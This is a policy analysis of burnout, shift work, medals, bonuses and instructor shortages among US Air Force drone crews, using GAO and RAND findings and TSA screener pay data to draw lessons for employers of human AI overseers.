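Several findings suggest that long hours contribute to burnout among drone crews. In a 2011 study by Joseph Ouma, Wayne Chappelle and Amber Salinas of the Air Force's medical research service, Predator and Reaper operators most often blamed burnout on long hours and short staffing, changing shifts, remote bases with few services, and badly designed workstations, according to GAO's summary. In written answers to RAND, only 13% of participants in one command and 8% in the other mentioned health, a theme that combined sleep and fatigue with psychological strain. Gal and colleagues describe a study by Wood and others that found raised distress among drone crews but no current cases of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) caused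 by remote warfare. The more distressed crew members did not regard remote warfare as an important cause of their distress.

But people's complaints depend on what they are asked. When GAO's interviewers asked crews directly about their health, participants in 13 of the 14 focus groups said that witnessing or causing violence had harmed them psychologically. A crew member can believe this and still rank the night shift as the worst part of the job. One participant explained that an F-16 drops its bombs and leaves, while a drone crew may watch the target for hours beforehand and then has to inspect the bodies. A 2018 study by Chappelle and colleagues likewise found that crews react emotionally to the people they target or protect, whatever the distance, though the way it selected participants limits how far its results apply.

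In 10 of the 14 groups, participants said they or their colleagues had not understood at first that the job involved killing. In 2010, Chappelle and two co-authors advised that sensor operators should know this before training, and expected some candidates would then decline. Employers who hire people to review violent or abusive material should likewise tell candidates frankly what the job involves, early enough for them to turn it down.

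In the Israeli study, Gal and colleagues gave questionnaires to 41 drone operators at one base in 2014 to find out who suffers most. Average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the clinical cut-offs, and nobody appeared to have clinical PTSD. Operators with more than three years in the job averaged 5.69 on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 63, compared with 2.58 for newer operators, and they also scored higher on stress and distress. Operators with combat experience did not differ significantly from those without it. Gal and colleagues suggest that the senior operators' symptoms might reflect burnout that builds up over a career.

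The results fit that explanation but support it only weakly. Only nine of the operators had no combat experience, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. The researchers also made 50 comparisons between groups and found four statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce two or three. And Israeli operators get more demanding work as they become more senior, so the difference may not come from length of service itself.

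*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of US Army drone operators in which 8.2% developed PTSD within 24 months, compared with a typical 10–18% among deployed combat troops. Elsewhere the review says operators' rates are comparable to those of some combat troops or even higher, and it does not reconcile the two statements. The Army figure may be too low, because a PTSD diagnosis normally requires exposure to a threat of death or serious injury, and doctors may decide that an operator thousands of miles from the fighting does not qualify.

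According to the review, crews who carry out strikes report more guilt and shame than crews who only do surveillance, and they go over their missions more afterwards. Preliminary evidence suggests that they are also more burned out, although their rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ. Killing therefore seems to add its own burden, and it may add to exhaustion. Surveillance crews are an imperfect stand-in for AI overseers, since they also watch people suffer and can't always help.

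In *Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 Chinese military operators stationed at high altitude. Badly arranged work schedules had the highest risk score of any hazard, just ahead of lack of oxygen. The survey covered hazards such as dust, radiation and poor equipment, so it cannot show whether schedules do more harm than combat.

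Short staffing and rotating shifts probably cause much of the exhaustion among drone crews, while killing causes most of the guilt. A company that has too few people monitoring its AI systems and rotates them through night shifts should expect some of the same exhaustion, but it would be wrong to predict that a third of them will burn out. Reviewers who work ordinary office hours have even less in common with drone crews.

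Being watched and recorded is another source of strain that AI overseers may share with drone crews. Senior officers often watch a crew's video live, and they can replay it when a mission goes wrong. Participants told RAND that this put them under heavy pressure to perform. Aurora records every session of its remote assistants, who may feel similar pressure even though fewer lives are at stake.

### Sleep and false reports of rest

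GAO's focus groups in 2019 included 105 pilots and sensor operators at Cannon, Creech and South Carolina's Shaw Air Force Base. Their shifts rotated every five to eight weeks. Health staff at Creech told GAO that three or four months on one shift would be better, because the body needs time to adjust. Participants in 12 of the 14 groups said it was hard to get enough sleep, and participants in 13 said shift work had damaged their family or social lives. People on the midnight shift had to choose each weekend between keeping to their sleep schedule and seeing their children. One participant said an informal survey in the unit had found that people who spent months on nights slept three or four hours at a time, then flew combat missions for eight to twelve hours.

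Counting the groups that raised a problem can exaggerate how common it is, since a few people may speak for everyone in a group. Still, GAO's 2014 report, which came before the cut in combat lines, recorded similar complaints from drone pilots about sleep and rotating shifts.

The Air Force requires crew members to rest before a flight, and anyone whose rest is interrupted must tell a superior and either start a new rest period or not fly. But health officials at one base told GAO it was well known that drone crews often misreported how much they had rested. Participants in one focus group agreed. They did not want the Air Force to stop them from flying, because the mission would suffer and their colleagues would have to do the extra work.

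This evidence comes from one focus group and officials at one base, so it can't show how often crews misreported their rest. Crews said they treated a safety check as a formality because they cared about the work and each other. That reason is believable, and it makes the problem harder to fix. May Mobility asks its robotaxi assistants a similar question at the start of every shift. If the company has no one to take over from a tired assistant, that assistant has the same reason to claim to be rested. An employer who wants honest answers needs spare staff on every shift, and probably a measure of fatigue that doesn't rely on self-reporting.

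Leave records were misleading. RAND learned that many crew members did not request leave because they expected a refusal, and that superiors often refused requests in conversation, without any paperwork. A manager who counted only the refusals on file might have concluded that crews were getting the time off they wanted.

Medical care was hard to fit around the shifts. At Creech, a flight surgeon came twice a week, and a psychologist's post had been empty for nine months when GAO visited. An internal Air Force assessment in 2018 estimated that staff at Creech lost 20,714 working hours a year getting medical care, equivalent to the work of 11.5 people. Two-thirds of GAO's participants said the Air Force had never assessed their stress and fatigue from the job.

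### Protected time away from combat

The Defense Department's rules call the period at home between deployments "dwell". Drone crews who flew combat missions from Nevada were at home, so the rules counted them as always in dwell and gave them no protected rest.

RAND proposed counting anyone assigned to combat shifts as in combat, and counting only time free of those shifts as dwell, not ordinary leave or days off. Its simplest arrangement added a fourth shift. Each group of crews would work days, evenings and nights in turn, for the same number of weeks each, then spend that many weeks on normal office hours, training and catching up on other duties. This gives a combat-to-dwell ratio of 1 to 0.33 and requires a third more people. Adding two such shifts would give 1 to 0.66 and require two-thirds more. An employer with 30 AI monitors on three rotating shifts would need 10 more for the first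 arrangement and 20 more for the second.

Rotating one person at a time would be more flexible, but RAND warned that it would make violations harder to see. Everyone notices when a commander calls a whole squadron back early, but people may not notice when one tired pilot loses a few weeks of training time.

Hardison and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Etzion, Eden and Lapidot, which found that people who left their jobs temporarily for military reserve duty came back less burned out than colleagues who had stayed. Research had not established how long a break needs to be or how long its benefits last, so RAND suggested starting with a small amount of dwell (time away) and measuring the effect as the amount increased.

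Commanders might also have used any extra staff to fly more missions rather than to lighten workloads. Some participants told RAND that the Air Force had taken on more missions when it added people before. Others wanted to avoid night shifts by stationing crews in places such as Hawaii or Guam, where it is day when it is night in the eastern United States. Companies that monitor AI systems remotely can often place staff in other time zones more easily than an air force can.

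In 2017 the Air Force approved a combat-to-dwell policy, which it planned to complete in 2024. Under the policy, a unit would either fly combat missions or train, but not both at once, which required many more crews. Between August 2015 and September 2019, the number of pilots assigned to Predators and Reapers rose 45%, from 908 to 1,320. But authorized positions rose from 1,168 to 1,652, so the shortfall fell only from 22% to 20%. The shortfall among sensor operators grew from less than 10% in 2016 to 28% in 2019. Crews were still training during combat missions.

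GAO recommended in 2020 that the Air Force track whether it was gaining crews fast enough to meet the 2024 date. The Air Force only partly agreed and did not carry out the recommendation, which GAO has since closed as no longer valid. Officials said in 2024 that they had enough crews, which may help explain why. Having enough crews makes protected time possible but does not guarantee it, and it remains unclear whether squadrons received the protected time they were promised by 2024.

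The Air Force has recently turned a group of drone squadrons into a full wing, according to Creech Air Force Base's *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW* (O'Shea, 2026). GAO had described a new wing as necessary for combat-to-dwell. But demand for the Reaper is rising again, and in October 2025 the 11th Attack Squadron, which had trained crews in take-off and landing, flew in combat for the first time. When RAND visited, crews assigned to that squadron probably saw the work as a welcome break from combat shifts. The Air Force has also reactivated another Reaper squadron at Creech, Task & Purpose reports. If the new combat work requires more crews than are available, protected time will be easy to cut.

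### Initiatives marked complete

In late 2015 Air Combat Command set up the Culture and Process Improvement Program to deal with the crews' wider complaints. The program collected nearly 2,500 comments through surveys and visits and turned them into more than 140 initiatives. In February 2018 the Air Force told Congress that 57% of the initiatives were complete. In its final report, in June 2019, the program claimed "an almost 90 percent solution". The command closed the office that had been tracking progress, and the Air Force stopped tracking the 17 initiatives that were still open.

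GAO found that the office called an initiative "complete" once it had done its own part and passed the initiative to another part of the Air Force, which might not have finished the work or even be close to finishing it. Seventeen of about 140 initiatives were still open, which leaves 88% closed, so the "almost 90 percent" figure seems to count the initiatives the office had closed.

The office had marked as complete both the drone wing that did not exist and a plan to lengthen shift rotations to four to six months, but every squadron GAO visited still rotated shifts after five to eight weeks. The Air Force had promised to give doctors and chaplains the clearances they needed to enter secure drone facilities, but at one base they still lacked them. An initiative on childcare for round-the-clock workers led to two new programs, yet Creech had no childcare on base, and the centers at Cannon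 were open only from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays.

The program's real achievements included opening drone operations at Shaw, which gave crews another place to live, and creating an advanced weapons course for sensor operators. Other completed items, such as renaming "Reconnaissance" squadrons "Attack" squadrons, required little more than an order. Changes that needed extra staff or buildings were harder to finish.

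Management marked changes as complete without checking that they had happened. A few squadrons' shift schedules would have shown that the promised change to rotations had not. Repeating RAND's burnout questionnaire every year would have been a broader check, and RAND had recommended an annual anonymous survey. Senior leaders at several bases told GAO they feared that crews would see the program as a failed promise.

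## The dispute over medals for drone crews

The improvement program did complete several changes meant to raise the crews' standing, including new squadron names, a new way of logging flight time and a medal. The Pentagon had tried to honor drone crews with a medal in 2013 but withdrew it after two months.

### The Distinguished Warfare Medal

On February 13, 2013, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone crews, cyber specialists and others who affected combat from a distance. He said the existing medals did not recognize that kind of contribution. The medal would reward a single extraordinary act, such as carrying out a drone strike or defeating a cyberattack. A senior commander would have to certify the act's effect on combat, and the civilian head of the Army, Navy or Air Force would have to approve each award personally.

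American military medals have an official order that governs how people wear them, and many treat it as a ranking of honor. The Pentagon placed the new medal ninth among some five dozen, just below the Distinguished Flying Cross. That put it above the Bronze Star, which many soldiers earn in combat, and the Purple Heart, which goes to those wounded or killed in action. The ranking partly reflected officials' expectation that they would rarely award the medal, according to Garamone's *New medal to retain place in order of precedence* (2013).

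The day after the announcement, the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW), the country's largest organization of combat veterans, objected to the medal's ranking and warned that the medal could damage morale. Members of both houses of Congress soon introduced bills to lower its rank. Critics called the medal the "Nintendo Medal" and the "Purple Buttocks", according to East Idaho News' *New Military Award for Drone Pilots Draws Hill Protest*.

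Chuck Hagel, who succeeded Panetta on February 27, first defended the ranking but then ordered a review. On April 15 the Pentagon announced that he had canceled the medal. On the advice of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he replaced it with a small device to be worn on existing medals, as Garamone reported in *Hagel eliminates Distinguished Warfare Medal* (2013).

Many opponents had asked for less than that. John Bircher, a spokesman for the Military Order of the Purple Heart, said veterans' groups objected only to the medal's rank (Freking, *Lawmakers, Vet Groups Panning Pentagon's New Medal*). The leaders of 19 veterans' and service organizations wrote to President Obama that no one disputed the impact of drone crews, but they wanted the medal to rank below the Purple Heart (McCauslin, Hickey and colleagues, 2013).

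### Achievement or risk

Supporters of the medal thought a high honor could reward what someone achieved. If a drone crew in Nevada saves a platoon from an ambush, the platoon is as grateful as it would be if the crew had been there. In his reply to the VFW, Hagel added that several medals for achievement without valor already ranked above the Bronze Star.

Senator Joe Manchin answered him in a Senate speech, *Military Medal Precedence* (Manchin, 2013). He said that medals such as the Legion of Merit reward distinguished service over a long period, so their rank could not justify placing the new medal above the Bronze Star and Purple Heart. The new medal was for a single act, as the Bronze Star can be, but it ranked higher even though the act was performed in safety. A group of 48 lawmakers wrote that they could not support the ranking where the recipient had faced no "imminent mortal danger".

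Manchin's narrower argument is better, because a general rule ranking medals for danger above other medals would also require demoting the Legion of Merit, which he was not proposing. The lawmakers' principle still has some force, since an organization that asks people to risk death has good reason to reserve some honors for those who accept the risk. But the principle is irrelevant to Panetta's complaint that drone crews lacked any suitable award, and most of his critics agreed with that complaint.

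### How an honor can lower a job's standing

The Pentagon could set the medal's rank but could not control how other service members regarded it. Medals are ranked in a single list, so placing this one above the Bronze Star and Purple Heart lowered the standing of the people who held those. They were numerous and widely admired, and the obvious way for them to defend their own medals was to point out the risks that drone crews had not taken. As a result, a medal meant to draw attention to the crews' achievements started a national argument about how safe they were. Bircher warned that veterans might look down on it, and anyone who received it would have worn a ribbon that colleagues already treated as a joke.

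Manchin described a precedent in his speech. During the Second World War the Army gave aircrews the Air Medal, and General George Marshall told President Roosevelt that this had hurt the morale of the infantry, who were suffering heavier losses. So the Army created the Bronze Star, the medal veterans were defending in 2013, as an equivalent for ground troops.

None of this proves that the Distinguished Warfare Medal lowered the standing of drone crews. McCauslin and colleagues wrote of a "huge morale problem" in the ranks but gave no measure of it, and nobody seems to have surveyed attitudes to drone crews before and after the announcement. Still, the risk is plausible enough for an employer to avoid. If a hospital suddenly ranked its AI auditors above its surgeons, for example, it would probably hear many complaints about what auditors can't do.

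### The "R" device and the campaign medal

The Pentagon introduced the replacement, a quarter-inch bronze letter "R" for "remote", in January 2016. It shows that the recipient earned a medal for direct, hands-on action that affected combat, without exposure to enemy attack. *Pentagon Debuts 'R' Award Device for Drone Warfare to Mixed Reviews* (Seck, 2016) reports a quieter reception. Carl Forsling, a former Marine pilot, liked the device because it gave people an award at the appropriate level and showed that they hadn't earned it for staff work. Joshua Blanco, who had operated Army drones, thought crews who saved lives deserved their own medal.

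The Air Force presented its first "R" devices at Creech on July 11, 2018, and singled out five airmen. Two of them, a pilot and a sensor operator, had watched a truck with a heavy machine gun repeatedly drive out of a garage, fire at friendly troops and drive back in. They noticed civilians across the street and judged that the gunfire was not yet effective, so they waited until the truck was back in the garage before destroying it with their only missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force awards first Remote device* lists critical thinking among the grounds for selection, which in this case included the decision to wait.

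The device may also go on the Legion of Merit, which ranks above the Bronze Star. By February 2019 commanders had referred a few drone strikes for possible Legions of Merit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards* (2019). A drone pilot could thus receive the higher medal for a single strike, the outcome Manchin had opposed, but this medal was an old one that soldiers already respected.

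On May 22, 2019, the Air Force established a second award, the Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal, and it announced the criteria that October. A recipient must meet four conditions, for service on or after September 11, 2001:

- assignment to a unit directly supporting an approved combat operation, such as those in Afghanistan and Iraq
- a job in drones, cyber operations, space or intelligence and surveillance (the Air Force considers people in other jobs case by case)
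- personal, hands-on use of a weapon system with a direct and immediate impact on the operation
- no physical exposure to hostile action, or risk of it.

People who already hold a campaign medal for the same period of service can't also receive the Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force releases criteria for new Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal*. The medal gives drone crews a counterpart to those that deployed troops receive, without placing one group over the other. The fact sheet *Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal* lists its value toward enlisted promotion as zero points, so it doesn't help a sensor operator who hopes to be promoted. That need not be a slight, since a campaign medal mainly records that someone took part.

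### What crews said about being valued

Hardison and colleagues held their focus groups for RAND after the 2013 medal had been announced and then cancelled. They asked participants whether they agreed that "Other people in the Air Force don't understand how important our work is." Participants agreed strongly, with each occupational group averaging between 3.8 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. They called themselves the Air Force's "red-headed stepchild". One said fighter pilots went out of their way to call them operators instead of pilots, and others said people compared the job to playing video games. There were also protesters at the gates of Creech.

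The study gives no comparable figure for other Air Force jobs, and mechanics or cooks might well agree with the same statement. In their opening written answers, about 20% of respondents mentioned a lack of understanding, compared with roughly 80% who mentioned short staffing.

Crews did feel some appreciation within their own units. In seven of the eight groups for which RAND reports results, participants on average gave favorable ratings to how well their unit's leaders recognized people who deserved it. The exception was a group from a newly formed squadron that handled take-off and landing. Crews also thought highly of the mission, which was their favorite part of the job.

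So crews could believe that the rest of the Air Force looked down on them and still care about the work. That counts against the simplest prestige explanation of box-checking, that people stop trying because nobody respects the job. It doesn't rule out the indirect version, because RAND could not interview cadets who never volunteered or crew members who had already left.

In some of the complaints grouped under "understanding", participants said they often did not know how their work affected the larger mission, and that this weakened their motivation. These complaints had little to do with admiration, so a medal would not address them, but regular reports from the troops the participants supported would.

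### Whether recognition changed anything

In April 2016 the Air Force renamed eight drone squadrons, with about 1,300 people, from "Reconnaissance" to "Attack". Reaper squadrons already had the "Attack" name, and the Predator squadrons were due to switch to Reapers. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force approves RPA initiatives* explains that the squadrons' core missions stayed the same and that most of the cost was for signs and stationery.

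The Air Force also began to let crews log their hours over hostile territory as combat time instead of "combat support time", wherever the crews were based. The new rule depended on the danger to the aircraft, so it avoided the question of danger to the crew, which had led to the medal's cancellation. A spokeswoman said the change would not affect pay or the process for awarding medals, according to Air Force Times' *Stateside Air Force drone pilots can now log combat time for overseas flights* (2016).

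There appears to be no published evidence linking the awards, the new names or the logging of combat time to retention or performance. Colonel Julian Cheater, who commanded the wing at Creech and presented the first "R" devices, called them a "big morale boost" but offered no figures. GAO listed the renaming, the medal and the combat-time rule among the completed initiatives but did not measure their effects.

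The available retention figures don't show whether the medals or the new names affected how many pilots stayed. Among 18X pilots who had finished their first commitment, the share accepting a bonus to stay rose from 47% in fiscal year 2016 to 63% in 2017. This followed the renaming and the combat-time rule, but the Air Force had also raised the maximum bonus from $25,000 to $35,000 a year. The share then fell to 55% in 2018 and 53% in 2019, the years of the first "R" devices and the campaign medal.

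The Air Force could have tested whether the new name affected reenlistment by comparing the eight renamed squadrons with those that had been "Attack" squadrons all along. Crews in both groups simultaneously gained the right to log combat time, so a change in the gap between their reenlistment rates might have reflected the name. The switch from Predators to Reapers would have made the result harder to interpret, but even a rough comparison would have been more informative than a commander's impression.

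### Recognition and influence

An employer can give AI overseers symbolic recognition, such as a title or an award, which affects how other people regard them. It can also give them influence over decisions, so that their objections can change what the organization does. The two are easy to confuse. The combat-time rule was almost purely symbolic, because it changed an entry in a pilot's records but not the work, pay or chain of command.

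Symbolic recognition costs little money and is probably worth giving. One of the airmen honored in 2018 hoped the "R" device would give outsiders a better sense of what drone crews do. Recognition is safer when it comes through awards that colleagues already respect, which is roughly how the device works. An employer of AI overseers would need different criteria, because the Air Force's awards require a direct effect on a battle and a good overseer may go months without visibly affecting anything. If a company honors only dramatic catches, it will overlook the reviewer who correctly approved hundreds of cases, and may encourage others to raise needless alarms. It would be fairer to base awards on overseers' results on planted errors and a review of how they handled difficult cases.

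No award can make up for a lack of authority. If a product manager can overrule a reviewer without giving a reason, the reviewer will learn that objecting is pointless, whatever her title is. Employers can check how much influence overseers have by counting how often their objections delayed or changed something, and how often someone overruled them and had to explain why in writing.

Formal authority can also have little effect in practice. Cheater said in 2019 that crews had full license to stop flying if a pilot became too tired, and that the squadron and the command it was supporting would settle the matter without going through him. This gave crews real influence over a mission, but those who misreported their rest to spare their colleagues, as GAO heard that year, were unlikely to use it.

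## Bonuses, contractor pay and the loss of instructors

The Air Force also tried to keep its drone crews by paying them more. In September 2019 it had 1,320 drone pilots for the 1,652 positions Congress had funded, and 919 sensor operators for 1,277, according to GAO.

### Why hiring didn't close the gap

Between August 2015 and 2019, the Air Force added 412 pilots but also 484 authorized positions, so the number of empty posts rose from 260 to 332. Much of the growth in positions came from the combat-to-dwell policy, which was meant to relieve crews but increased the measured shortage before any crews got relief.

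Between 2015 and 2019, the Air Force fell slightly short of its recruitment targets for drone crews, reaching on average 95% of its target for new pilots and 88% of its target for sensor operators. It met the yearly pilot target once and never met the one for sensor operators. Officials said that screening for behavioral and mental health problems during basic training disqualified about 11% of prospective sensor operators. They saw no need for a signing bonus for pilots, because the force was growing every year and the mission attracted people, and the extra money went to people the Air Force had already trained.

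### Who took the pilots' bonus

In 2016 the Air Force offered drone pilots $35,000 a year if they committed to five more years, or $175,000 in all (Bailey, *$35,000 bonuses available for RPA pilots to stay beyond initial commitment*, 2016). In fiscal year 2019, 75% of eligible drone pilots who had previously flown crewed aircraft accepted a bonus, compared with 53% of 18X pilots. The difference had been three percentage points in 2017.

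GAO doesn't explain the difference, but age is one likely reason. Pilots trained on crewed aircraft generally owe the Air Force ten years of service and 18X pilots owe six, so 18X pilots are further from a 20-year military pension when they decide whether to stay. They also have more of their careers left in which to earn a civilian salary.

The acceptance rate for all drone pilots was about 60% in both 2018 and 2019, which hides a trend. The 2019 rate implies that about two-thirds of the eligible pilots were 18X officers. As they replace the older group, the combined rate will fall towards the 18X rate even if nobody's attitude changes. In 2016, the combined rate was about 55%, the same as for former crewed-aircraft pilots alone, so very few 18X pilots can have been eligible. The jump in 18X acceptance between 2016 and 2017 may therefore reflect the choices of a few pilots.

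Acceptance is also different from retention. A pilot can turn down the bonus and stay anyway, keeping the option to leave later, so actual retention may be higher than the acceptance rate. Other pilots take the bonus but would have stayed without it, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the bonus worked. The rate covers only pilots whose commitments are ending, a small part of the force in any one year.

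The Air Force usually aims for 60–65% of eligible pilots to accept the bonus. It derived that target from established fields that fill nearly all their posts and are not growing much. The number of drone pilots it required rose by about 74% between 2015 and 2019, and officials admitted that meeting the target would still have left them short of pilots.

For other pilots, the Air Force uses a better measure, the cumulative continuation rate. It estimates the share of officers entering their sixth or eighth year who will complete fourteen years if people keep leaving at current rates. If 90% stayed each year, 48% of officers entering their eighth year would complete the seven years through their fourteenth (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The 18X field was too new in 2019 for the Air Force to calculate this rate reliably. Any employer with a new oversight team will have the same difficulty for several years,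 and during that time should count departures directly and ask people why they are leaving.

### Sensor operators and the contractors

Sensor operators had been leaving in larger numbers since 2012, according to an Air Force memorandum of February 2017. In 2016 only 44% of those finishing a first term reenlisted, a rate 19% below the average for enlisted flyers. The extra monthly pay requested in the memorandum began in November 2017. The Air Force added a reenlistment bonus in October 2018 and offered bonuses again in July and November 2019.

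| Sensor operators who reenlisted | Fiscal year 2017 | Fiscal year 2018 | Fiscal year 2019, to May |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 35 of 84 (42%) | 51 of 91 (56%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Second term | 25 of 42 (60%) | 60 of 75 (80%) | 52 of 66 (79%) |
| Third term or later | 54 of 65 (83%) | 63 of 75 (84%) | 50 of 59 (85%) |

The increase in first-term reenlistment between 2017 and 2019 is too large to attribute to chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference that large would occur less than once in 500 times. But something other than the money may have caused it. In the same period, the Air Force opened drone operations at Shaw and began awarding the "R" device. GAO doesn't report what happened to reenlistment among enlisted flyers who got no new incentives. If their rate also rose, the bonus explains less of the increase.

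The Air Force competed with contractors for experienced sensor operators. In justifying its reenlistment bonus, it said contractors were offering them more than $100,000 a year. A senior leader at one base put contractors' pay at two to four times the military's, and said this made the Air Force a pipeline for them. In every focus group GAO held with senior sensor operators, participants said the bonuses were too small to affect whether they stayed. Nearly half of the sensor operators who answered GAO's questionnaire (19 of 41) were dissatisfied with their total pay, compared with 13 of 64 pilots.

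These complaints are compatible with the rise in reenlistment because the two came from different people. The biggest increase was among first-termers, who have less experience to offer a contractor. A modest bonus may make no difference to someone a contractor would pay double. An organization that trains AI evaluators will be in a similar position if AI labs can pay them much more.

Pay was only part of the problem. In exit interviews, departing drone personnel said they had wanted more exercises, deployments and temporary assignments elsewhere. Leaders at one base said people who needed a break from constant combat moved to the Air National Guard or left the military. Others pointed out that Creech had hundreds of pilots and one wing commander, so most pilots could see they were unlikely to reach the top. A bonus compensates people for these conditions but doesn't change them, so the Air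 Force has to keep paying it as long as they last.

### What attrition costs in new recruits

Air Combat Command officials told GAO they assumed that about 30% of drone pilots would have to be replaced each year. The number of new pilots needed to fill every post within a year is:

new pilots = (attrition × current pilots) + (authorized positions − current pilots)

With 1,320 pilots and 30% attrition, the Air Force would need 396 new pilots to replace those who leave, or 728 to fill its 332 empty posts as well. At 20% attrition, a figure chosen here only for comparison, it would need 264 to replace those who leave, or 596 to fill every post.

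The difference between 30% and 20% attrition grows over several years. Suppose the Air Force trains 396 pilots a year. At 30% attrition, it stays at 1,320 pilots indefinitely. At 20%, it has 1,452 after one year, 1,558 after two and 1,642 after three, which almost closes the gap without adding any training places. The calculation is slightly optimistic because it treats new pilots as available immediately, when training them takes about a year.

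The 30% assumption probably includes many pilots who moved to other Air Force jobs, such as teaching or staff work, or returned to crewed aircraft. If 30% resigned each year, only 12% of any group would remain after six years (0.7⁶), yet 18X pilots can't normally resign before then. The Air Force has to replace pilots who transfer too, but a retention bonus won't affect how many do. An employer of AI overseers should count resignations and internal transfers separately, because a company that keeps promoting its best reviewers into other departments can run short of them even if few resign.

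### The instructor cycle

Most active-duty crews learn to operate the Reaper at Holloman. In 2015 its training squadrons had only 63% of the staff they were supposed to have, and the Air Force drew up a "Get Well Plan" to fill every instructor post. In March 2017 the Air Force told Congress it had met its goal and would sustain it. Holloman then had 93% of its authorized pilot instructors, and a few months earlier it had reached 91% for sensor operator instructors. By September 2019 it had 75% of its pilot instructors (110 of 147) and 58% of its sensor operator instructors (82 of 141).

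A training official told GAO that losing experienced crew members leads to further losses. When they leave the Air Force, squadrons have fewer people to fly missions and fewer to send to Holloman as instructors. The remaining instructors have more work, their morale suffers and some of them leave too. Holloman then trains fewer crews, so the squadrons stay short-staffed. GAO didn't calculate how many instructors left because of overwork. The official's account fits the fall in the fill rates, but other demands on experienced crews could also have caused that fall.

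The fill rates understated the shortage of instructors. The Air Force had calculated how many it needed from a 2009 course of 49 training days, but by July 2019 the course lasted 83. If the need for instructors rises in proportion to the length of the course, and the number of students stays the same, the Air Force should have had about 249 pilot-instructor posts instead of 147. Its 110 pilot instructors would then have filled 44% of the posts. The same adjustment gives a fill rate of 34% for sensor operator instructors.

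Air Force documents support this rough estimate. They show that active-duty instructors could have taught only 47% of the course even with every authorized post filled. In July 2019 they were teaching 27%, contractors were teaching 53%, and nobody was teaching the remaining 20%. The Air Force was thus competing with contractors for experienced crew members while relying on contractors to train replacements.

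Of 25 new instructors due to arrive for the session that began in August 2019, 17 had never been an instructor or evaluator in a squadron. They needed extra training before they could teach certain classes, but they counted as filling a post while they trained. In June 2019 a commander dealt with the shortage of instructors by suspending about 15% of the course. This let Holloman produce crews faster, but it either made those crews less prepared or left some of the teaching to their squadrons, which were also short of people.

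An employer whose experienced AI reviewers both train newcomers and handle the hardest cases could fall into the same cycle. Moving trainers onto the queue can clear a backlog within a month, but fewer newcomers get trained, so the team is smaller the next year. Managers should recalculate how many trainers they need whenever the training changes, and they shouldn't count people who are still learning to teach.

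The Air Force now updates its instructor requirement every year from the planned number of students and adjusts it when the course changes. It used this method to set a new figure in December 2023. By June 2024 combat-to-dwell was in place, according to documents that GAO reviewed. The shortage had ended partly because the Air Force needed fewer people. GAO doesn't say how much that contributed, or whether people stayed because of the bonuses.

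### The pay rise for airport screeners

Screeners at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) are a simpler test of how pay affects retention. They search X-ray images of airport baggage for weapons that are rarely there, a task close to the watching that Mackworth studied. In a 2019 audit, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, blamed low pay and poor career prospects for rapid turnover among screeners. The audit also found that the turnover had harmed aviation security, according to Government Executive's *One in four TSA screeners quits within six months*.

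In July 2023 TSA raised pay by as much as 30%, to match the pay of other federal employees. Attrition among screeners fell from 17.1% in 2022 to 12.5% in 2023 and 8.6% in 2024, according to TSA's *One year later*. The 2024 figure covers only part of the year, so the full-year rate may have been higher. The drop is still much larger than any change the Air Force can attribute to its pilots' bonus.

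The timing makes it harder to tell whether higher pay reduced attrition at TSA. HSToday's *TSA officially implements new compensation plan* reported that the agency's attrition had fallen 61% since October 2022. That is hard to reconcile with TSA's own figures, which show screeners' attrition falling by about 27% between 2022 and 2023. But if attrition did drop substantially before the higher pay arrived, screeners may have stayed because they expected the raise, which Congress had funded in December 2022, or because the job market had weakened.

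Everett Kelley, the president of the screeners' union, told Congress in May 2026 that both the pay rise and a new seven-year labor contract were responsible for the lower attrition (Kelley, 2026). The parties agreed on the contract in May 2024, so it can't explain the fall in 2023, but it may have helped keep attrition low afterwards.

The raise didn't resolve all of the screeners' complaints. TSA's employee engagement score, which reflects people's sense of purpose at work, rose four points in 2023, according to FEDagent's *TSA Needs to Tackle Root Causes of Employee Unease*. But GAO found in February 2024 that the agency still hadn't identified the root causes of screeners' dissatisfaction with communication and work-life balance. TSA's leaders then turned to career ladders and clearer steps for promotion, Federal News Network reported in *TSA looking beyond 'honeymoon phase' for frontline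 workforce*.

These figures don't measure whether better-paid screeners find more weapons. Lower turnover should help, because it leaves more experienced people at the machines, and the inspector general's finding suggests the same. But someone who stays for the salary can still stop looking carefully. TSA regularly tests its screeners covertly, so it could compare their detection rates before and after July 2023, ideally separating long-serving screeners from recent recruits. If the long-serving screeners also improved, experience alone is unlikely to explain the change.

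Government shutdowns then interrupted the pay. Screeners had to work without paychecks during the long shutdown in the fall of 2025, and a partial shutdown in 2026 brought widespread absences. According to Karp, in *Airport Checkpoints Face Challenges Despite Trump's TSA Pay Plan*, the number of screeners failing to report for work had dropped 43% since March 27, but unscheduled absences were still high at some major airports. These figures count absences, not resignations, but they suggest that a good salary keeps people at work only if it arrives on time. Employers who hire AI reviewers through agencies or on short contracts should consider how reliably they will be paid as well as how much.

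### Drone crews in 2026

The Air Force offered reenlistment bonuses to 89 enlisted specialties in 2025 but only 24 in 2026, citing its staffing needs, in a year of strong recruitment and high retention. Drone sensor operators aren't on the 2026 list in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Offering Fewer Reenlistment Bonuses in 2026* (2026), but they weren't on the 2025 list the magazine published either, so the 2026 cut didn't remove them. Mechanics who maintain the Reaper did lose their bonus in 2026.

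Sensor operators may still receive special duty pay, but the Air Force no longer publishes its list of jobs that earn it. They are probably missing from the bonus lists because the Air Force thinks it has enough of them, which would fit what officials told GAO in 2024.

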